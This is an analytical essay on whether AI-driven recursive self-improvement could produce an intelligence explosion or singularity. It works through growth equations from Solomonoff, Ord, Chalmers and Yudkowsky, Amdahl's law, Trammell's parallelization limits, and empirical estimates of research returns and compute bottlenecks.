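The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described a similar loop four decades earlier. In the usual retelling, computer speed doubles every two years while people design the computers. AI researchers that run on those computers then take over the design work. When the computers become twice as fast, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and the sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... is 4, so the singularity comes at the end of year four. This growth follows the power law with p equal to 2.

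The original model was slower and had money in it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that a research community twice as large would halve it in two. He wrote two equations, in which the constant a stands for his letter A:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the partly artificial community of computer scientists, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. More scientists make computing cheaper, so each dollar buys more AI researchers.

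Solomonoff found that c becomes infinite in finite time for any positive spending. If R is 1, meaning one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole community, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, this takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the self-improvement loop.

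The second equation is the weak point. In Jones's terms it sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so a given research community keeps cutting costs by the same percentage however much it has already cut them. Solomonoff recognised how much depended on this. Costs had kept falling only because transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors, and for technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He thought infinity "a bit high" as a forecast, but considered growth of at least a hundredfold very likely within the 11 years of his middle case. Ord notes that chip makers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep up the pace.

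In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff came closer to the popular claim about size than he did in his equations, arguing that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science. His reason was that human scientists can exchange only what they can put into words, while every part of a large machine has rapid access to every other part in full detail. He offered no measurements to support this argument, but if he was right, λ could exceed 1 for a single large system even though it stays below 1 for a group of separate researchers.

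### Faster than exponential, but with no singularity

Under the power law, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation, and that accelerating growth in general need not end that way. His main example is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate is now the logarithm of A, which rises slowly with size. When A grows from a thousand to a million, the rate only doubles. Suppose the time scale is chosen so that the logarithm doubles every year. A system that starts at 2 reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than four billion after five. That is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date. A system with p equal to 2 that also went from 2 to 4 in the first year would reach its singularity at the end of the second.

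The difference lies in how quickly the doublings get shorter. Under the power law each one takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, as in 1, 0.76, 0.58 and so on, and the total is finite. With A log A, successive doublings shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and that sum grows beyond any limit. For any equation dA/dt = f(A) in which f(A) stays positive, the time needed to reach infinity is

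T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting value of A to infinity

There is a singularity if this integral is finite and none if it isn't.

Ord suggests that such growth might arise if AI researchers learn a little from one another. If A is the number of researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A, then progress is proportional to A log A. He concedes that this result depends on narrow conditions. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 restores the singularity, and a modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find would remove the acceleration.

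Suppose a measure of AI capability, A, grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Under the power law, this pattern would point to a singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), which reaches about 1,300 times its starting value after a year and never becomes infinite. We can't tell from a limited stretch of data which equation applies, because the integral depends on f(A) at every higher value of A. A system's percentage growth rate can therefore rise with its size without leading to a singularity.

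### Chalmers and Yudkowsky on returns

Good's 1965 argument needed a premise about how much better each new machine would be. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in *The Singularity* (2010). His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If an AI is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10 percent per generation, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations.

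The thesis alone gives exponential growth over generations. If every generation takes equally long, a constant 10 percent gain corresponds to r equal to 1. Growth that is faster than exponential in time requires gains that are more than proportionate, or generations that get shorter. Chalmers treats the second possibility separately as a "speed explosion" and credits it to Solomonoff. He also imagines a combined case in which each generation of machines needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years, although he adds that the laws of physics would end the process earlier.

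The thesis fails if returns diminish. Chalmers considers a 10 percent gain that leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He cites Alan Turing, who differed only modestly in ability from an average person but helped bring about the computer. The example shows a large return at one step, but it doesn't show that the next step will be as easy, which is what β measures.

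Any version of the thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence, as Chalmers acknowledges. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. In chess, for example, players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. Ord observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore exponentially in those odds. A singularity depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

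In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks more directly how much further cognitive work an AI gets back when it spends its cognitive work on larger, faster or better-designed minds. He illustrates these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" with a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. This k is a multiplication factor, unlike the constant in the growth equation.

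Below 1, the reaction dies out. Yudkowsky calls the corresponding case for AI a fizzle. It assumes that each equal step in performance needs many times more computing than the last. An AI that puts in work w gets back only log(w), and reinvesting that adds almost nothing. With w at 1,000, the return is 6.908 at first and 6.915 after one reinvestment, and further rounds change it only beyond the third decimal place. Growth is more limited here than under a power law with p between 0 and 1, where it slows but has no ceiling.

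If the value is slightly above 1, he calls the result combustion. The premise is that AI systems will get about the same returns as the world economy, which has reinvested its discoveries for centuries and grown roughly exponentially. AI would gradually raise the growth rate, and each system would contribute only a small part of the total.

The third case, an explosion, needs returns far above 1 that arrive quickly. Yudkowsky defends it partly by pointing to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more selection. People have also never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could. He admits that the evolutionary comparison is "incredibly oversimplified". It covers only two steps, and the effort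 natural selection needed may be a poor guide to what engineers would need.

If k stays constant and every round takes the same time, growth is at most exponential, even when k is far above 1. A larger k makes the growth faster, but its speed also depends heavily on the length of a round. In the first human-made reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was slow enough to control only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

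## More copies, faster copies and the time each round takes

The equations in the last section treat AI labour as one quantity, whether a developer increases it by running more copies of a system or by running each copy faster. They also assume that every improvement takes effect at once, but in practice many have to wait for the next system. Both simplifications can make a larger AGI look faster than it would be.

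### The workforce one developer could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer has enough computing power for the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The estimate divides the tokens OpenAI could generate in a day by the tokens that correspond to one researcher's working day:

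10^13 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

The 500,000 is the average output of AI models on a benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives the range.

Chan and colleagues took their method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), a post for the research institute Epoch AI. Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated tens of millions of digital workers, but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could then do, and they called the calculation speculative. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than present systems. If it cost a hundred times as much, their central estimate would fall to 200,000. The developer would also have to use all of this capacity for research and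 leave none for its customers.

The AI workforce could grow quickly. The price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of this. At those rates, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and a little over two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

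"Twenty million researchers" describes the amount of work done per day, not the number of copies. Suppose one copy generates 100 tokens a second around the clock. It produces 8.6 million tokens a day, or about 17 researcher-days of work, so the developer would be running 1.2 million copies. Only the total amount of work per day matters for a job that splits into independent pieces, but when every step in a chain of reasoning depends on the last, 1.2 million copies finish no sooner than one.

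### Work that has to happen in order

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general limit in 1967. If a fraction f of a job can go S times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

times as fast. However large S becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − f). Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this formula to scientific research. Making 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast, because the other 60 percent takes as long as before.

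The table shows how much sooner a job finishes if the copies share all the work that they can do at the same time.

| Copies | 5 percent must happen in sequence | 1 percent must happen in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 times as fast | 9.2 times as fast |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 |
| 1 million | just under 20 | just under 100 |

If 5 percent of the work must be done in sequence, the first hundred copies provide most of the possible speedup, and increasing the number to a million adds about a fifth to it. Copies that think ten times as fast raise the limit on the speedup from 20 times to 200 times if the sequential part consists of thinking, but they don't change the limit if that part consists of waiting for a factory to make a chip.

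*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how people work with AI, contrasts Amdahl's law with John Gustafson's 1988 point that people with a larger computer often take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. If 5 percent of the work must be done in sequence, a thousand copies can do about 950 times as much as one copy in the same time. An AI developer could therefore investigate 950 times as many ideas in a month, but the results would still take a month. How much this speeds up progress depends on how many of the ideas build on one another.

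*The Novelty Bottleneck* treats the new, non-routine part of a task as Amdahl's sequential fraction, arguing that AI removes the routine work and leaves the novel part to people. An AGI, by definition, could do the novel part too. That would remove the wait for people, but some steps would still have to be done in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that certain problems in reasoning, planning and physical simulation are sequential in this way, and asks whether the industry should invest in faster processors as well as more of them.

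In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the effect of AI on a field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's formula fixes the strength of the bottlenecks by assuming that no amount of extra work on one part can make up for delay in another. In real research, extra work sometimes can, as when a good simulation replaces a slow experiment.

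### Trammell's limit on parallel research

People can also learn to split up work that once had to happen in order. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds this ability to a model of economic growth. Trammell notes that twice as many workers with twice as many machines can make at least twice as many chairs by repeating the same work, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one idea, since a second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

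In growth models like Jones's, every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could advance technology by any amount in any length of time. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

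His model therefore has another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever helps researchers to divide work, carry it out side by side and put the results together, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once. Useful research effort equals either the supply of researchers or the capacity to use them at the same time, whichever is smaller. After AI takes over research, there are three cases:

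- If the capacity grows at least as fast as the research workforce, the usual models hold.
- If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, each doubling of AI efficiency raises the AI workforce's contribution 2.64-fold, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides progress by 2.01. If the capacity to use that workforce were the tighter limit from the start and rose only 2.3-fold with each doubling, progress would still accelerate, but it would take about 33 months to become ten times as fast. If the capacity rose 2.01-fold, efficiency would keep doubling every 4.5 months and progress would never accelerate.

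Nobody knows the actual figure. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them, so we can learn little about the second limit from historical records. His model, like the usual ones, rules out an explosion with fixed inputs if r, the returns to research effort, is below 1. If r is above 1, his model allows an explosion but doesn't guarantee one.

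AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may learn to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much more they achieve in a fixed time.

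### Signals across a larger machine

Physical size also adds delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message and its reply take 40 milliseconds between two data centres 4,000 kilometres apart, roughly the width of the United States. A chip running at a billion cycles a second goes through 40 million cycles in that time. Between two chips ten metres apart, the same exchange takes about 100 cycles.

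The longer delay hardly matters when copies send each other finished results. It matters much more when a single computation has to pass between sites at every step, because a million exchanges would take 11 hours in travel time alone. Spreading a system over more buildings increases the total work it can do without speeding up each step.

Developers could not avoid sequential steps by using more chips to try every possible AI model at once and keep the best, because there are too many possible models. Trammell calculates that if a model has 10 trillion parameters and each can take only two values, there are 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With present technology, a device that merely stored them all would be so big that light could have crossed only a tiny fraction of it since the universe began.

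### Seven suspected bottlenecks

The futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel replied that none of these was likely to prevent an intelligence explosion, by which they meant a rise from human-level intelligence to between 100 and 1,000 times that level, largely through faster thinking. Even a rise that took a century would have counted as an explosion in their loose sense of the term.

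Loosemore and Goertzel expected governments to pay for AGI on the scale of the Apollo programme once it looked feasible. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies already deploy more capital, as a share of US output, than Apollo and the Manhattan Project combined. Loosemore and Goertzel also worried that the first AGI might need a supercomputer of its own. In that case, manufacturers might build hundreds of these in a couple of years, but not a million, so the intelligence explosion would start slowly. The workforce estimate suggests that there will be far more copies than that, as long as AGI costs about as much to run as present systems.

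They accepted that slow experiments could become a limit but thought it was some way off. People who run laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They argued that it would be an odd coincidence if research had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same time. This is a fair reason to think more researchers would speed things up today. It doesn't show that a thousandfold gain is possible, because once researchers are plentiful, waiting for experiments takes up most of the remaining time, as Amdahl's law implies.

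Loosemore and Goertzel's reply on bandwidth and the speed of light depends on how slow the brain is. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time a signal in optical fibre covers 300 kilometres, so even a very large machine could pass signals between its parts faster than a brain does. Loosemore and Goertzel did think a single mind might be hard to enlarge if its working memory requires every part to connect to every other part, because the connections would then multiply much faster than the parts.

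They answered every objection about designing better minds by pointing to faster hardware. An AGI that could not improve its own software could still run it on chips a thousand times as fast. They called this route "more mundane and reliable", but ordinary processors' clock speeds had levelled off at a few billion cycles a second in the mid-2000s. Most later gains came from doing more operations at once, which helps more with running extra copies than with speeding up a single train of thought.

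### Improvement in rounds

Even a fast AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each round of this loop takes the generation time. Ord compares the loop to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, and a smooth curve describes them well enough, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

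If A_n is the system's capability after n rounds, then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f(A_n) is the gain that a system of capability A_n makes in one round. Suppose the gain is A². The smooth version of this equation, dA/dt = A², starts at 1 and reaches its singularity after one unit of time. If one unit is the length of a round, the stepped version has only reached 2 by then. It continues with 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Those gains are enormous, but every number in the sequence is finite.

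Ord shows that if every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, the total improvement by any given date is finite, however large the gains from each round. Only a limited number of rounds fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never go below some minimum length.

The 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues changes considerably when improvements arrive in rounds. Both columns of the table use their equation with the same starting pace. In one column, every improvement takes effect immediately, and in the other, improvements take effect only at the end of a three-month round. Chan and colleagues say that training a leading model can take three months or more.

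| Months | Capability with immediate improvement | Capability with three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 54 | 9.1 |
| 18 | about 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | past the singularity | 109 |
| 30 | past the singularity | about 2,000 |

If every round takes three months, the singularity at 19 months disappears, and a thousandfold gain takes about 30 months instead of 18. That assumption is probably too pessimistic. Developers can keep improving a finished model with further training or better tools, and put it back to work almost at once. More efficient training would also let models reach a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how far such methods could shorten the loop.

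### Ord's condition for a singularity

A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter without limit, and do so fast enough. Ord proves that two conditions must both hold. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit before some date, and the gains from all the rounds must add up to infinity, so that capability passes every finite level.

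One of his examples produces a singularity and another does not. In the one that does not, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, a little over two years in, it is a 620-digit number. There is still no singularity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows beyond any limit, so infinitely many rounds would take forever.

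In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to capability. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total, while their gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity in the 101st year. Capability starts at 1 and grows very slowly for most of that century, having gained about 10 after ten years, 69 after fifty and 415 after ninety-nine. Over any period that people would care about, the process with a singularity is far less dramatic than the one without, so whether an equation has a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous the next few years would be.

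A shrinking doubling time doesn't show that the generation time is shrinking either. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, with a round every three months, the doubling time falls from three months to about eight days by the fifth round, while the generation time stays at three months. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

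Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades to develop, and a better main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, and he expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same.

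### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases if each round improves the system by a fixed percentage and rounds have a minimum length. For example, each round might improve the system by 10 percent and take 100 days while people do the research.

At first, capability grows exponentially at a human pace, doubling about every two years. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. If each round is 10 percent shorter than the last, the lengths add up to 1,000 days, which is when the singularity would come. But if no round can take less than a day, the shortening stops after 44 rounds, around day 990, with capability about 66 times its starting level. Growth is then exponential again, but at machine speed, with capability doubling every week. At that pace, capability would pass a million times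 its starting level about 100 days later. At some point it approaches a ceiling and growth slows, giving the curve an S shape.

If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, progress during the machine-speed phase would be linear. Ord considers the fixed percentage quite plausible but doesn't claim to have shown it.

The height of the ceiling matters as much as the speed of the climb. Ord lists several places where it might be:

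- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- Resources may run out. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may make far less of a given amount of computing than some other kind of program would.
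- Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- The climb may stall before any of these limits, because of shortcomings in the AI that began it.

Improvement might also slow because the system becomes too large or complex to improve easily. This would contradict the claim that a bigger AGI would change faster. An intelligence explosion could therefore end well short of perfect intelligence, and explosions that began with different systems could end at different levels.

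Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even without the more extreme kinds of growth. If AI made progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup would be possible even if 5 percent of the work still had to happen in sequence at today's speed. Ord expects safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's understanding of the new systems to speed up less.

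## What past research shows about returns to size

Whether a self-improving AI would accelerate depends largely on r, the returns to research effort. No fully automated laboratory exists yet in which to measure r, so economists and AI researchers estimate it by comparing how fast research effort grew in the past with how fast technology improved. The longest such record covers the whole human population.

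### Population and invention

For most of history, the world's population grew at a percentage rate roughly proportional to its size, according to Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He explained this with two assumptions. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if everyone is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Technology also limits how many people the land can feed, so population rises along with it. Together these give

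(1/N) × dN/dt = gN/(1 − α)

where N is the population, g is research productivity per person and α is labour's share of output. The growth rate is proportional to N, so p, the exponent in the growth equation, is 2.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In his best-fitting line, annual growth is proportional to population, at 0.524 percent per billion people, and the line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

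| Year | Population (millions) | Actual annual growth in the following period | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | about 0 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

He also let the growth rate depend on population raised to a power, where an exponent of 1 would make the growth rate exactly proportional to population. His four estimates of the exponent ranged from 0.91 to 1.43. He inferred that research output had risen at least roughly in proportion to population, though he advised taking the estimates "with a grain of salt".

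Inventions spread between countries, so the theory doesn't predict that big countries will grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world. Testing the theory requires societies that had no contact with each other, and rising seas created some around 10,000 BC. When Columbus restored contact, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area: the Old World, the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools. If size made no difference, the chance of that order would be 1 in 24. But four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

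The pattern broke down in the later twentieth century. Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes how the world economy's doubling time had been shrinking on a path that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. But population growth peaked in the 1960s. Kremer's line predicts growth of over 4 percent a year for today's population of more than 8 billion, but the actual rate is below 1 percent. Kremer attributed the slowdown to rising incomes, because richer people have fewer children.

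Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a past feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, which led to more people, who produced more ideas. Rising incomes broke the link between output and population. An AI developer could restore the loop, since better software or more revenue would let it run more AI researchers without waiting for children to grow up.

The early data are poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He argued that a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as continuous acceleration. One commenter replied that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and that a model with several separate jumps needs more assumptions. Another contributor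 to the piece estimated that the growth rate of world output has risen with the 0.55 power of output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy would have raised its growth rate by 46 percent. That effect is weaker than Kremer's but still implies faster-than-exponential growth.

### Research productivity in chips and other fields

Better modern data show that progress has needed more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing each field's rate of progress by its number of researchers. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

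The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold. It also fell in farming and medicine. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

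Falling research productivity shows that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. The chip industry's research effort doubled about four times while transistor counts doubled more than twenty times, so r was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, r was about 0.3. These values overstate r for a software-driven explosion on fixed chips, because the spending figures include equipment as well as labour. As Chan and colleagues note, counting growth in labour alone gives a lower r.

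### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad uses evidence like this to argue against the singularity hypothesis, which is the claim, as he understands it, that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and doubts that its defenders have supplied any. He treats weaker economic claims about AI separately and thinks they deserve serious consideration.

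Besides the burden of proof, he gives four reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find. A single slow step can hold back a whole process. Physics, energy and money limit hardware. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess. Chalmers's thesis of proportionate gains would require returns to hold up despite all four.

Defenders accept that ideas get harder to find but argue that the number of AI researchers could grow quickly enough to compensate. In the chip industry, each doubling of transistor counts needed only about 15 percent more research effort, while an AI that became twice as efficient could supply twice as much research labour. This answers the objection in principle, but whether the extra labour would be enough in practice depends on the value of r for AI software.

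Chan and colleagues address slow steps by citing a 2026 model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. They acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks those will be, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Training data could run short sooner, since the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of progress. Developers now rely partly on model-generated data, which works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

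Thorstad's point about chess depends on how skill is measured, since a linear rise in Elo ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But a developer who needs ten times as much computing for each equal gain on a useful scale still has a problem. On the burden of proof, defenders can cite the acceleration of human population and output as a precedent, but the break in that trend around 1960 and Garfinkel's doubts about the data both weaken it.

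### Estimating r for AI

To estimate r for AI, researchers first measure efficiency by tracking how much computing it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 over seven years, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. Researchers then measure research effort, for example by counting the people who publish in the field. If that number had doubled every year, r would be about 1.35, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

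This method can estimate r, but it reveals little about λ and β separately. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, many pairs of λ and β with the same ratio fit equally well. Telling these pairs apart requires periods in which research effort grew unusually fast or slowly, and the history of AI is short. This is a reason for caution about the λ of 1.40 used in the 17-month calculation.

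Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) made the first detailed estimates for software in *Estimating Idea Production*, comparing simple ratios with more elaborate statistical methods. They put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish but above 1 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the available evidence that feedback from AI researchers could overcome diminishing returns. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies suggest that AI software progress would slow with a fixed research workforce, so any lasting acceleration would require another feedback loop.

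Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues give the 90 percent intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last lies entirely above 1.

The table converts these values into the factor by which research effort must grow with each doubling of efficiency for the next doubling to take just as long. Each doubling would double the AI workforce, so progress accelerates if that factor is less than two.

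| Estimate | r | Research effort needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, from Bloom and colleagues' data | 0.3 | about 9 times as much |
| Lowest end of Ho and Whitfill's intervals | 0.38 | 6.2 times |
| Stockfish | 0.8 | 2.4 times |
| Break-even | 1 | 2 times |
| Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate | 1.2 | 1.8 times |
| Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate | 1.9 | 1.4 times |
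| Highest end of their intervals | 3.2 | 1.2 times |
| Chips, from Bloom and colleagues' data | about 5 | 1.15 times |

The intervals understate the uncertainty because they don't include errors from the choice of what to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published in each subfield. If useful ideas also came from neighbouring fields, that count misses some of the research effort. This biases r upwards if those fields grew faster than the subfield, and downwards if they grew more slowly.

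Most estimates also cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out later training and better tools. Cunningham and colleagues cite efficiency gains of 3-fold a year for pretraining and, in one recent estimate, 10-fold a year for everything together. If the number of researchers grew at the same rate in both cases, the higher figure would roughly double r.

The most serious bias in the other direction comes from computing power. AI developers' stocks of chips grew very quickly during the years these studies cover. Some of the progress that the studies attribute to researchers may have depended on the extra chips, which a software-driven explosion would not have.

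### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If careful thought can replace many of those experiments, millions of AI researchers could make fast progress on the chips they already have. Otherwise, most of them will be waiting for computing time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closer to the truth.

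They combine research computing K and labour L into a single measure of research effort:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose computing and researchers have equal weight, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the amount of computing stays the same. Research effort then rises about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and only 1.98-fold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, no number of researchers could raise it more than twofold.

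The condition for an explosion after full automation therefore depends on σ:

| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r must be above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r must be above 1/(1 − γ), or 2 if the inputs have equal weight |
| Below 1 | β must be below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion.

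They estimated σ from 27 observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. If a 1 percent rise in relative wages goes with a 2 percent rise in chips per employee, σ is 2.

The first version of their model counts raw computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58. In this version, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so an explosion is possible if r is above 1.

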